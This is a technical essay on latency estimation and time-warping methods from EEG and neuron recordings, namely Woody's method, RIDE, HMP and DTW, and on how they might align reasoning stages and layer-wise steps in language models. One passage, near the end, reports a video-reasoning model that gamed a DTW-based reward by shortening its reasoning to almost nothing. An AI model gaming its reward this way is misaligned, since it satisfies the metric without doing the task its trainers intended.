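$$\hat\tau_k=\arg\max_{\tau}\sum_t x_k(t+\tau)\,r(t),\qquad r_{\text{new}}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k(t+\hat\tau_k)$$

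In a simplified example that ignores the means, the reference waveform is 1, 2, 1 and a trial's samples are 0, 1, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. At each of the five possible positions, the method multiplies the three reference values by the three samples they line up with and adds the products. The sums are 2, 3, 8, 12 and 8. The fourth is the largest, so the method places the response at the fourth position.

The weakness is that the reference waveform comes from the same trials whose latencies it is used to estimate. *Single-trial ERP Quantification Using Neural Networks* explains that wrong latencies distort the next reference waveform, which makes the latencies worse in the next round.

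In *A characterization of a single-trial adaptive filter and its implementation*, Arpaia, Isenhart and Sandman (1989) hid the same 400-millisecond waveform at a random moment in each of 100 simulated trials and added increasing amounts of noise. Once the waveform made up less than about 8% of a trial's variance, errors in the estimated latencies grew rapidly, but the final average kept nearly the right shape down to about 5%. A convincing average is therefore no evidence that the latencies on single trials are right, especially since matching even noise alone to a reference waveform can produce a peak.

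Other rhythms in the recording can also cause the method to line up trials incorrectly. One person in their tests had strong alpha waves, a brain rhythm of about 10 cycles per second, and the method lined up the trials by these waves instead of by the P300. Filtering out everything above 8 cycles per second solved this. Slow drift is harder to remove because its frequencies overlap with those of the response. In another person, no P300 emerged, and the researchers concluded that the method had only lined up chance regularities.

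Later tests of the method's accuracy gave conflicting results. In the 50-trial simulation described earlier, its estimates were within about 6 milliseconds of the true latencies. *An EEG Classification-Based Method for Single-Trial N170 Latency Detection and Estimation* found that the method's estimates were far off even when the signal was strong.

### Separating what moves from what stays

Woody's method shifts the whole recording, but part of every trial keeps a fixed delay after the stimulus. Shifting the trials to line up a late response blurs the early visual response. Residue iteration decomposition (RIDE), the correction that Murray and colleagues used in their study of memory in older adults, separates the two. It treats each trial as a sum of three clusters of brain responses:

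$$x_k(t)=s(t)+c(t-\tau_k)+b(t-r_k)+\varepsilon_k(t)$$

The cluster $s$ is locked to the stimulus and $b$ to the button press at time $r_k$. The intermediate cluster $c$ is locked to neither, and its latency $\tau_k$ is unknown. Without $c$, this would be the regression model that Smith and Kutas use for overlapping responses, which needs the time of every event in advance. RIDE has to estimate the waveforms and the missing latencies together:

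1. Match each trial to the ordinary average to get a first latency for the intermediate cluster.
2. To estimate one cluster, subtract the current estimates of the others from every trial. Line up what remains at that cluster's latencies and take the median across trials at each moment. Do this for each cluster in turn until the waveforms stop changing.
3. Use the intermediate cluster as the new reference waveform, estimate its latencies again and return to step 2. Stop when the latencies no longer change.
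4. Replace the medians with means, place each cluster at its typical latency and add the clusters up. The sum is the corrected ERP.

The median protects the estimates from unusual trials. If the remainders at one moment are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 30 microvolts, their mean is 10 but their median is 5. Each estimate is used in the next subtraction, so an error could otherwise grow from round to round.

RIDE works best on large, late responses such as the P300 and the N400. According to Murray and colleagues, it needs about 30 to 40 trials per condition, and large artefacts can distort its latency estimates. The intermediate cluster may also contain several responses with separate latencies, but RIDE can only shift them together.

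Their study asked whether recollection in older people can fail completely or only becomes less precise. When people had to recall each word's place on a circle, about 66% of their answers were centered on the right place, with a typical error of 15 degrees. The remaining answers were spread evenly around the circle, as guesses would be. The circle appeared two seconds after the word, long after the brain response of interest, so the researchers could leave out the cluster for the button press.

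If recollection sometimes fails completely, the voltage shift that accompanies it should be absent for guesses and present for better answers. The corrected results described earlier fit this prediction. In those results, the more accurate answers had errors of up to 10 degrees, the less accurate ones 11 to 35 degrees, and the guesses 36 to 90 degrees. When the researchers sorted the trials into finer groups of 10 degrees, accuracy explained 59% of the variance in the size of the shift over the left side of the head and 47% over the right. These percentages are for averages over 21 people, which vary much less than single trials. A direct comparison of the more accurate and less accurate answers found no overall difference in voltage, only one that depended on the electrode.

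At least one person contributed only 20 trials to the most accurate group, fewer than RIDE needs. Murray and colleagues also warn against applying RIDE after the fact to strengthen an effect. Before they began, they had reason to expect more jitter in older people.

### What realignment does to a classifier

Correcting for latency can remove information as well as noise. *Assessing the influence of latency variability on EEG classifiers* (Li, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) used RIDE to separate the two effects in data from 194 people who had learned a set of faces. On some trials, the same face appeared twice in a row, and on others, an unfamiliar face came first. The researchers trained EEGNet, a small neural network, to tell from one second of EEG from a single trial whether the face was a repetition. Chance accuracy was 50%.

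| Recordings given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original trials | 75% |
| Intermediate cluster only | 71% |
| Jitter within each condition also removed | 77% |
| Delay between the conditions also removed | 69% |

Jitter within a condition made the trials harder to classify, while the delay between conditions made them easier to classify. People recognise a repeated face sooner, so the delay is a real difference between the two kinds of trial, and moving all trials to a common clock removes it.

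The delay had also created a misleading pattern in the averages. Earlier studies had described an effect of repetition about 400 milliseconds after the face, and the averages showed another effect of opposite sign after about 600 milliseconds. A single response that comes earlier in one condition would produce both effects. If the response is 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0 in one condition and 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 in the other, the difference is 0, 2, 2, −2, −2, 0. When Li and colleagues removed the delay, the reversal disappeared, which suggests one shifted process rather than two.

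The reversal also sometimes made a classifier trained on one moment of the original trials do worse than chance at a later moment, because the same voltages now indicated the opposite condition. Researchers who train a classifier on a network's activations at one token position and test it at another could look for below-chance accuracy as a sign of a shift.

The increase to 77% is less reliable than the drop to 69%. Li and colleagues ran RIDE separately for each person and each condition, so they used a trial's condition to realign it and then used a classifier to predict that condition. This alone could have raised the accuracy, and a practical classifier would not have the condition label. The last step had the same advantage, yet accuracy fell.

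The researcher also has to choose the time windows for the clusters. After looking at the averages, Li and colleagues ended the stimulus-locked cluster at 300 milliseconds. *App-based mindfulness meditation training enhances cognitive flexibility* (Rempel, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), a study of adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder, extended it to 500 milliseconds.

### A trial as a sequence of brief patterns

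A decision probably involves more than one hidden event. *Trial-by-trial detection of cognitive events in neural time-series* (Weindel, van Maanen and Borst, 2024) models the whole interval from the stimulus to the response. Its hidden multivariate pattern (HMP) method assumes that the same events occur in the same order on every trial, separated by gaps of random length. Each event is a short pulse shaped like half a sine wave. It has its own scalp pattern, strong at some electrodes and weak or negative at others, which is the same on every trial.

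The method first compares the recording at each electrode $c$ with the pulse, which gives a similarity $h_c(t)$ for every moment. It then combines the electrodes into a match for event $i$:

$$m_i(t)=\exp\Big(\sum_c \big(h_c(t)\,\omega_{ci}-\tfrac{1}{2}\omega_{ci}^2\big)\Big)$$

The weights $\omega_{ci}$ describe the event's scalp pattern. In practice, the researchers first reduce the electrode signals to a few combinations that account for nearly all the variance.

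A good match is not enough, because the same pattern can turn up by chance elsewhere in the trial. HMP also considers how plausible the timing is. Each gap follows a gamma distribution with shape 2:

$$p(t)=\frac{t}{\theta^2}\,e^{-t/\theta}$$

This distribution has a mean of $2\theta$. Very short gaps are unlikely, gaps of about half the mean are the most common, and a few are much longer. With only one event in a trial of length $T$, the probability that it occurs at time $t$ is proportional to the match multiplied by the probabilities of the gap before it and the gap after it:

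$$P(t)\;\propto\; m(t)\;p_1(t)\;p_2(T-t)$$

Suppose a trial lasts 400 milliseconds, and the event's pattern matches the data equally well at 100 and 300 milliseconds. If the gap from the start of the trial to the event averages 100 milliseconds, and the gap from the event to the end averages 300, the earlier time is about 14 times as probable. When a trial has several events, the time of each depends on the times of its neighbours. An algorithm that passes through the trial once forwards and once backwards adds up the probabilities of all possible combinations of times.

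The researchers don't know the scalp patterns or the average gaps in advance, so they start with a guess and use it to calculate the probable times of the events on all trials. They then use these times to recalculate the patterns and gaps, and repeat both steps until the fit hardly improves. To find the number of events, they fit one event near the start of the trial, search for a second one after it, and continue until they reach the average response time. The simulation in HMP's *Quickstart*, a guide to the software, has 200 trials with four events at average times of 50, 200, 400 and 650 milliseconds. The method finds four events, at about 48, 210, 422 and 682 milliseconds.

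Weindel and colleagues also simulated 1,000 trials without any noise and broke the assumptions one at a time:

| What they changed | What the method found |
|---|---|
| One event depended on the stimulus but not on the other events | It missed this event and found the others |
| Two events happened at the same time on average | It found both but got their times wrong |
| One event was a lasting oscillation | It missed this event and found the others |
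| One event occurred on only 40% of trials | It found the event but gave it a time on every trial |
| One event occurred on only 20% of trials | It missed this event and found the others |

The result for 40% is the most troubling, because the method also estimates a time for the event on the other 60% of trials, where the event didn't occur. The list of estimated times doesn't show which ones are false. Noise also causes errors. When the signal was as strong as the noise, the method recovered almost everything, but when it was a tenth as strong, the estimated times and scalp patterns were fairly far from the true ones.

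The requirement that events follow one another also limits which experiments researchers can analyse. In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, people did two tasks in quick succession. The researchers fitted HMP only to trials on which the second task started 1,200 milliseconds after the first, because with a shorter delay, steps of the second task could begin before the first task was finished.

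One test on real recordings used a task in which people respond to rare and frequent letters. Rare letters normally produce a P300. Weindel and colleagues fitted the two kinds of trial separately, without specifying the number of events in advance. The method found three events for frequent letters and four for rare ones. The extra event came 365 milliseconds after the letter on average, with a standard deviation of 77 milliseconds, and had the positive voltage over the top of the head expected from a P300.

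### Two old laws as an outside check

A method that searches for pulses will usually find some, so the events need support from evidence the method did not use. The contrast-judgement experiment by Weindel, Borst and van Maanen provides such support. Its two striped patches always differed in contrast by 5 percentage points, but their average contrast ranged from about 4% to 96%.

Two laws from the study of perception make opposite predictions for this design. According to Piéron's law, people take less time to perceive a stronger stimulus. If $C$ is the average contrast, the time is

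$$t=t_0+\beta\,C^{-\alpha}$$

with positive constants. According to Fechner's law, the perceived difference depends on the ratio of the two contrasts:

$$d=k\,\ln\frac{C+2.5}{C-2.5}$$

At an average contrast of 5%, the patches have contrasts of 7.5% and 2.5%, a ratio of 3. At 95%, they have contrasts of 97.5% and 92.5%, a ratio of 1.05, and the perceived difference is about a twentieth as large. Higher contrast should therefore make the patches quicker to see but harder to tell apart, and the response time combines both effects.

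The researchers fitted one HMP model to all the trials, using a 25-millisecond pulse and without giving the model the contrast. As contrast increased, the two gaps between the first three of the five events became shorter. Each shrank by about 7 or 8 milliseconds over the full contrast range when people hurried, and Piéron's law described these gaps best. The two gaps after the third event became longer as contrast increased. The first grew by about 46 milliseconds when people hurried and by about 296 milliseconds when they aimed for accuracy.

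This pattern is hard to explain if the events are arbitrary. When people aimed for accuracy, they took longer at higher contrast. If the method had only cut each trial at fixed fractions of its length, every gap would therefore have grown with contrast, but the early gaps shrank.

The share of correct answers is an even stricter test, because HMP did not use it either. The researchers took the sum of the two later gaps as the decision time and fitted a model in which evidence builds up at a rate set by Fechner's law. Fitted to these times alone, the model explained 83% of the variation in correct answers across contrast levels when people aimed for accuracy and 66% when they hurried. Fitted to the whole response time, it explained 84% and 3%. Isolating the decision time made a large difference only when people hurried, which is when perception takes up a larger share of the response time.

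The evidence for the laws themselves is uneven. When people hurried, Fechner's law predicted decision time hardly better than a straight line did, with a typical error of 18.2 milliseconds for both. The researchers also chose which gaps to add together after seeing which ones got longer with contrast.

The check is stronger evidence for a boundary between perceiving the patches and deciding between them than for the exact number of events. In the first version of the study, the pulse was 50 milliseconds long and the method found three events. During peer review, Weindel and colleagues halved the pulse length and found five. The main conclusions about the two laws did not change, and one reviewer noted that the number of events depends on the pulse length.

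Finding a pulse also doesn't prove that the brain produced one. In a simulation where the last event was a gradual ramp, the method still detected the event, with almost the same scalp pattern. The researchers could tell a ramp from a pulse by aligning the trials at the estimated time and looking at the signal just before it. In the real data, the fourth event began abruptly, but the last one built up gradually, and more slowly when the decision was harder. This fits gradual accumulation better than a single step.

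### Stages in written reasoning

The closest counterpart in a language model is a long written solution, with tokens or sentences in place of milliseconds and the dimensions of the residual stream in place of electrodes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 divide such texts into stages without a fixed schema.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, recorded the activations of one layer at the last token of every sentence and compressed them into a shorter vector $z_t$. They assumed that the model is in one of a few hidden stages at each sentence, and that each stage has its own rule for how the vector changes:

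$$z_{t+1}=A_{s_t}z_t+b_{s_t}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad P(s_{t+1}=j\mid s_t=i)=T_{ij}$$

Here $s_t$ is the stage at sentence $t$, $A$ and $b$ define the rule for that stage, and $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between stages. As in HMP, the researchers alternated between estimating the stages and estimating the rules, with forward and backward passes through each text. They chose the number of stages with a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity.

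They compared four reasoning models with their base models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of general questions. In the Llama pair, the share of neighbouring sentences in the same stage rose from 0.70 to 0.82. It hardly changed in two of the three Qwen pairs, so the word "persistent" in the title describes only some of the models.

The most consistent difference was that all four reasoning models scored higher on a measure of how far the transitions depart from choosing the next stage at random. If a text stays in its current stage with probability $p$, and each of the other $K-1$ stages is less likely than under random choice, this measure equals $p-1/K$. Using the reported persistence for $p$ and the effective number of stages for $K$ reproduces all eight reported values to within 0.02. The measure therefore adds little to the other two and doesn't establish that the stages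 come in a particular order.

The controls give better evidence that the stages depend on how the text progresses. When the researchers shuffled the sentences, the model with several stages predicted the next activation worse than a model with a single rule. They had also trained the compression to place neighbouring sentences close together, which could have produced an artefact. They repeated the analysis with sentences that were not neighbours, and the differences between base and reasoning models remained.

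They also deliberately assigned the stages to the wrong sentences, which made the predictions much worse. They call this a causal intervention, but it changes only the labels in their statistical model, not the language model. Two other results are more direct evidence about behaviour. Transferring the reasoning model's dynamics to the base model improved its answers to difficult problems. In 11 of 12 comparisons, abandoning solutions whose early stages looked likely to fail also worked better than taking the most common of several answers.

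*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also clusters reasoning steps into stages and calculates the probabilities of moving between them. Some stages occur mostly at the start of a solution and others mostly at the end. The researchers treat this close link between stage and position as evidence that the stages are meaningful, but the same link would also appear if the clusters partly reflected position itself.

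Other studies look for a single change. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies change-point detection, a family of statistical methods for detecting when the behaviour of a series of values changes. The series here is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, which starts high while the possible answers vary and drops abruptly when the answer stabilises. This method estimates the moment separately for each text, but it relies on the model's outputs and does not identify the internal step behind the change.

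*ROM* (2026) uses activations to study the point where useful reasoning gives way to repetition. The researchers took 61 solutions by the model Qwen3-8B in which they had already located this point, and trained a classifier on the activations to distinguish the 20 tokens before it from the 20 after it. This classifier was right 85.9% of the time, while one based on words and word pairs reached 63.4% and one based only on position did no better than chance. The activations thus carry information about the change beyond the wording, although the researchers started from known boundaries and did not use the activations to discover them.

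*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reads activations at fixed percentages of the reasoning text instead of estimating the moment of an event. This amounts to stretching every text to the same length. A step that always comes 40 tokens after the start would be at 20% of a 200-token text and 4% of a 1,000-token one.

### What remains untried

None of these studies models the gaps between events as HMP does. The model used by Harrasse and colleagues implies a distribution for the length of each stage, but it is a restrictive one. If the text stays in its stage with probability $p$ at every sentence, the probability that the stage lasts $n$ sentences is

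$$P(n)=p^{\,n-1}(1-p)$$

With $p=0.8$, the average length is five sentences, but the most probable length is always one, so this rule doesn't fit a stage that usually takes about five sentences. Hidden semi-Markov models, which include HMP, give each stage's duration its own distribution and could represent such a stage.

Reading the network's hidden state only at the end of each sentence also hides any event within the sentence, and reading only one layer may miss the relevant step. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* reports that in successful solutions, hidden-state changes are spread broadly over the generated tokens but concentrated in certain layers.

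Applying HMP, Woody's method and RIDE to a network is still only a proposal by analogy. HMP would search for brief activation patterns separated by variable numbers of tokens, with the end of the prompt as the stimulus and the first token of the final answer as the response. Woody's method could similarly match the activity of one attention head across prompts. RIDE could separate activity tied to the prompt, activity tied to the answer and activity that moves between them, but it would have to assume that the three simply add together.

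HMP's assumptions would also be harder to defend in a network. Attention heads in the same layer work in parallel, so two steps can occur at the same token. A model may also skip a step on some problems, and HMP would still assign that step a time. Rerunning the prompt would not expose the error, because repeated runs are identical.

Researchers could first test the method on data where they already know when the events happen. Fincham, Lee and Anderson (2019) did this with a forerunner of HMP in *Spatiotemporal analysis of event-related fMRI to reveal cognitive states*. They used brain scans from a task with known boundaries between its parts, and the method located those boundaries accurately. In the name-completion task, a researcher could withhold the positions of the repeated name, fit the method to the activations and check whether it recovers those positions.

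The contrast experiment suggests a further test. If one event marks the end of an addition and the next marks the end of a comparison, making only the addition longer should lengthen only the gap before the first event. Patching would then allow a check that isn't possible with EEG. Replacing the activations at the estimated token should change the answer more than replacing them a few tokens earlier or later.

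## Can one sequence be stretched to fit another?

Shifting trials by the estimated latency of one event aligns them only around that event. If some trials run faster than others, the rest of each trial stays misaligned. Time warping aligns the whole trial by stretching and compressing its time axis to fit a common pattern.

Williams and colleagues developed a form of time warping for recordings of many neurons. They assume that each neuron has one response pattern for all trials, which serves as its reference waveform. Each trial $k$ has a warping function $\omega_k$, which converts clock time on that trial into time on the reference waveform. If the whole response comes 20 milliseconds late, then $\omega_k(t)=t-20$. The method looks for the reference waveforms and warping functions that minimise the mean squared error:

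$$\frac{1}{NTK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(r_n\big(\omega_k(t)\big)-x_{k,n}(t)\Big)^2$$

Here $x_{k,n}(t)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ at time $t$ on trial $k$, and $r_n$ is that neuron's reference waveform. $N$, $T$ and $K$ are the numbers of neurons, time points and trials. When $\omega_k(t)$ falls between two time points, the method takes a weighted average of the reference waveform's values at those points.

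A warping function has to be monotonic (always increasing), so it can't change the order of events. All the neurons on a trial share the same warping function. A single neuron usually fires too irregularly to reveal a delay, but thirty neurons with the same delay can reveal it together.

Like Woody's method, the fitting procedure alternates between updating the reference waveforms and realigning the trials. It penalizes jagged reference waveforms and alignments that depart far from clock time.

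### How much freedom to allow

| Warping function | Free numbers per trial | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shift-only | 1 | a late or early response |
| Linear | 2 | a shift and an even change of pace |
| Piecewise linear, one knot | 4 | a change of pace partway through |
| Fully nonlinear | up to one per time point | any change of pace, but not of order |

The best-known nonlinear method is dynamic time warping (DTW), which comes from speech recognition. It pairs the samples of two sequences so that the total difference between paired samples is as small as possible. The pairing starts at the first sample of both sequences, ends at the last sample of both, and at each step moves forward by one sample in one sequence or in both. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) gives these rules and applies DTW to written reasoning about medical images.

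Suppose one trial has the samples 0, 2, 5, 1 and another has 0, 0, 2, 4, 1. Let $C_{ij}$ be the absolute difference between sample $i$ of the first and sample $j$ of the second. The lowest total cost of reaching that pair is

$$D_{ij}=C_{ij}+\min\big(D_{i-1,j},\;D_{i,j-1},\;D_{i-1,j-1}\big)$$

The table shows these totals, with the first trial down the side and the second along the top:

| | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
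|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | **0** | **0** | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | **0** | 2 | 3 |
| **5** | 7 | 7 | 3 | **1** | 5 |
| **1** | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | **1** |

For the pair 5 and 4, the difference is 1. The totals above, to the left and diagonally before it are 2, 3 and 0, so adding the smallest gives a new total of 1 + 0 = 1. Tracing the route with the smallest total back from the bottom right corner gives the pairing in bold. It stretches the first sample of the shorter trial over both zeros of the longer one. Its total is 1, which is the difference between the two peaks.

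Stretching sequences this freely is risky when the data are noisy. Suppose two recordings, (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), contain only noise. Their sample-by-sample differences add up to 2, but DTW aligns the two 1s and gives a difference of zero.

Williams and colleagues saw the same problem in the simulation described earlier, where one noisy neuron's trials differed only by a shift. The shift-only model recovered the response accurately. The linear model did slightly worse, although it has just one more number per trial. DTW, combined with a standard way of averaging the warped trials, gave a noisy reference waveform and needlessly complicated warping functions. Okun (2020), in *Time warping reveals hidden features of neuronal population responses*, calls it counterintuitive that the restricted warps fit neural data better than DTW, and attributes this to the randomness of spikes. Williams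 and colleagues add that DTW can work very well when the noise is low and the distortions are complex.

A model can also be too inflexible. In a second simulation, five neurons fired on 75 trials, each with its own one-knot warp. The shift-only and linear models only partly recovered the firing patterns, while the one-knot model came close to both the true patterns and the true warping functions. On held-out data, the one-knot model explained 11.3% of the variance. Even the true model explained only 13.1%, because most of the variation in single spikes is random.

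### Sniffs, reaches and lever presses

Williams and colleagues tested the model on recordings from the mouse olfactory bulb, where neurons follow inhalation more closely than odour delivery. They gave the model the spikes of 30 neurons on 45 trials, aligned to odour delivery, and withheld the measured sniffs. The model's shifts still closely tracked the sniffs. After warping, a neuron's average response explained about twice as much of the variance on single trials as before, and 11% more than after aligning the trials to the measured sniffs. Letting the model stretch the trials as well brought no consistent benefit.

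In monkeys reaching towards a target, some neurons responded about 100 milliseconds after the target appeared and others responded around the time of the movement. The time between these two events varied from trial to trial, so shifting the trials to align the responses to the movement misaligned the responses to the target. A linear warp could align both.

The least expected result came from rats that had learned to press a lever twice, about 780 milliseconds apart, though the interval ranged from 521 to 976 milliseconds on most of the 1,265 trials. No rhythm appeared in the firing when the trials were lined up by the first press, by the second, or by stretching them to match both. The shift-only model showed that many neurons fired rhythmically, six or seven times per second. The plot for each neuron used shifts estimated from the other neurons, so the rhythm did not come from lining up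 that neuron's own noise.

The rhythm did not follow any behaviour the researchers had measured, and the shifts were only loosely related to the interval between presses. Williams and colleagues suggest that whisking or licking could cause it. They also looked at the local field potential, a slower voltage that reflects many cells at once. In one monkey, warping functions fitted to spikes had also lined up a rhythm in this signal, which was good independent support, but the same approach did not line one up in the rats.

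### Smooth curves and separate signals

Warping can go wrong even without noise. If a method minimises the squared difference in height between two curves, each mismatch counts in proportion to the time it takes up. The method can therefore almost eliminate a mismatched peak by squeezing it into almost no time. Krotov, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2025), in *Time-warping analysis for biological signals*, call this "pinching" and recommend elastic functional data analysis, which first converts each curve $x(t)$ into

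$$q(t)=\frac{\dot{x}(t)}{\sqrt{|\dot{x}(t)|}}$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the slope. The square of $q$ is the size of the slope, so adding it up over time gives the total distance that the curve rises and falls. Squeezing a peak makes it steeper but leaves this distance unchanged, so the mismatch no longer disappears.

Krotov and colleagues simulated 500 curves with two large peaks and a small one. Padding the shorter curves at the end, or stretching all of them evenly to one length, flattened the large peaks in the average and obscured the small one. Elastic warping preserved the small peak and estimated the heights of the large ones almost 100 times more accurately. The test favoured warping because the curves were smooth and always had the same peaks in the same order.

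The warping functions can also be analyzed as data. The researchers recorded the hand speed of two novices and a professional performer as they tried to hit a target with a bullwhip. After warping, the expert's speed curves varied less than the novices' did, but his timing varied about as much as theirs. This is only an illustration, since it involves three people. In a network, one could ask how much a step's position and content each vary.

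Both methods estimate the warp from the signal they are meant to clarify. In *Temporal alignment of electrocorticographic recordings for upper limb movement*, Talakoub, Popovic and colleagues (2015) instead fitted DTW to arm speed and applied the resulting warp to brain recordings. The recordings came from electrodes over the motor cortex of four patients as they reached for a target and then drew the hand back. The team warped the power at each frequency instead of the raw voltage, because stretching a wave to twice its length halves its frequency. In a network, one could similarly estimate a warp from one group of components and apply it to another, which would avoid fitting the warp to the activity under study.

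### The same step at different depths

Depth is the first ordering to consider in a network. The best evidence on whether the same step occurs at different layers for different inputs comes from prompts that combine two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Researchers call each fact a hop and call Lennon the bridge entity, because he links the two facts but isn't named in the prompt.

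Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layer at which each name first becomes readable. They used Patchscopes, a technique that copies an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe what the activation represents. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. These are the average layers for Llama 3 8B, which has 32:

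| Step | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge readable at the end of "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information passes from there to the last token | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Right answer readable at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The bridge appeared three layers later in the failed questions, and a warping function could describe that delay. But the transfer to the last token came earlier, so the first two steps swapped order, and a monotonic warp can't reorder steps.

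The change of order may be partly an artefact. The researchers detected the transfer partly by blocking attention between the two tokens. For questions the model answered correctly, they counted a block only if the model lost the right answer, but for failed questions they counted any change in the text. That looser test could make the transfer seem earlier. Each average also covers only the questions in which they detected that step. The bridge appeared later in failed questions in four of the six models they tested and earlier in the other two. The difference exceeded one and a half layers only in the two Llama 3 models.

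Depth may vary less in other cases. In the model that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines, the transition between the hops happens at layer 5. The bridge is readable by then, and the probability of the answer starts to rise afterwards. If the transition happens at the same layer for every question, the layers don't need to be realigned.

The order can break down further when a question needs more facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on two- to four-hop questions that the models had answered correctly. For two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge was first readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the last token of the subject, and the answer at layer 10.1, at the last token of the question. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6.

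An activation at layer 4 can't depend on one at layer 5, so in any single question with this order, the model can't have derived the early answer from the bridge in the form that Patchscopes detected. Not every name is readable in every question, so the averages could come from different questions. But Liu and colleagues also checked individual questions and found that inversion became more common with more hops. The inversion in Llama 3 remained after they filtered out noisy early-layer descriptions. Their other model, GPT-J, showed no inversion between the same two names. In its four-hop questions, the first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at layer 9.5.

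An answer that can be read from an early layer may not yet be the model's choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select among them. The answer's first appearance and its final selection would then be different steps, and a warp that matched them would be wrong.

### A later layer is not just a later moment

A neuron that responds 20 milliseconds late is still the same neuron, but an attention head in layer 9 can't act in layer 11, which has different heads with different weights. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, describe this in terms of dynamical systems. Each layer applies a different rule to a token's state, whereas the same network runs again for each generated token. Warping across layers therefore makes sense only for something that can appear at any layer, such as a name readable from the residual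 stream.

Biran and colleagues used back-patching to test how much depth matters. They took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. Depending on the model and the token, patching between at least one pair of layers corrected the answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had failed. They conclude that the bridge sometimes appears so late that the remaining layers lack the knowledge needed for the second hop.

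That is plausible, but back-patching sends the activation through some layers twice, so the extra computation may explain part of the improvement. A model with 32 layers also has 496 possible pairs of layers, and a case counted as a success if any one pair worked.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a deadline by inserting the correct bridge entity into the prompt's activations at different layers. The second hop starts to read the bridge in the middle layers, and a bridge inserted later than that arrived too late. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, the second hop continues reading until about layer 24. A long enough delay therefore changes the network's result, whereas a shift-only warp assumes that a late step delays all later steps equally and leaves the result the same.

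The assumption that all components share one warp is also doubtful, because heads can work in parallel and one may be late while another is not. Williams et al. and Okun both suggest allowing several warping functions per trial, such as one for each brain area. The equivalent in a network would be one function for each group of components.

Researchers could check for a shared warp by recording, for each question, the layers at which several intermediate names become readable. If the bridge and the answer are both two layers late, a shift is enough. If the gaps between steps all grow by the same factor, a linear warp fits. The check needs at least three steps per question, because a linear warp can perfectly match any two steps that come in the same order.

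### Stretching written reasoning

Warping suits generated tokens better than layers, because the same weights process every token. However, tokens are discrete, so there is no state between the activations at "Eiffel" and "Tower" for interpolation to estimate. Interpolating between two EEG samples, by contrast, estimates a voltage that existed.

He and colleagues avoid interpolation because their phases, introduced earlier, contain whole steps. With $K$ phases, step $j$ of a solution with $L$ steps goes to phase

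$$b=1+\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{L-1}\right)$$

Dividing every solution into the same number of equal phases is in effect a linear warp with both ends fixed. It assumes that every part of a longer solution is longer in the same proportion. Suppose there are five phases, and a five-step solution has one step of setup, three of calculation and one for the answer. A nine-step solution has five steps of setup and the same four steps after that. The last setup step of the longer solution then falls in phase 3, together with the second calculation step of the shorter one.

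Even a perfect warp would leave differences unrelated to timing. He and colleagues trained classifiers on activations to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, the classifiers ranked a right solution above a wrong one 68% of the time when the two could come from different questions, but only 55% of the time when both answered the same question. Chance is 50%, so much of the signal came from differences between questions. Even without measurement noise, a flexible warp could wrongly adjust for such differences as if they were differences in timing.

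DTW can handle uneven stretching, and Jaca and colleagues applied it to hidden states. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, generate text without random sampling. In about 90% of the pairs, both runs produced the same tokens for a while, then differed in one token and quickly diverged.

This study used DTW as one of several distances. The researchers used the total distance it produced but not the pairing of steps behind that total, so they did not establish which step of one run corresponds to which step of the other. They also calculated the distances in windows that moved along both runs at the same pace. If one run takes a detour longer than the window, no window will contain both versions of the step that follows the detour.

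*DWA-KD* (2026) uses a smooth version of DTW to train one language model to imitate another that splits text into tokens differently. DTW can match the two sequences in order because both models process the same text.

*MOSS-ChatV* (2025) reports a failure that also matters for comparing hidden states. The researchers trained a model to reason about videos and rewarded it when its written reasoning had a small DTW distance to an annotated example. The model cut its reasoning to almost nothing, because DTW must pair every step with something, so each extra step can add to the total distance. If every pair adds 0.2, a three-step text can match a three-step example with a total of 0.6, while a ten-step text totals at least 2. Letting the example match only part of the model's text avoided the problem.

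The total DTW distance between a short and a long solution therefore depends partly on their lengths. Gjølbye and colleagues corrected the paths of hidden states for length and found the clearest difference in programming, where harder problems were associated with more direct paths in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning training.

### When the steps change places

Suppose the two solutions in the earlier example, which work out the price and the quantity in opposite orders, both then work out the total. If the distance between two steps is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they differ, the best DTW match between the solutions has a total distance of 2. The total would be the same if the second solution had irrelevant steps in place of the price and the quantity.

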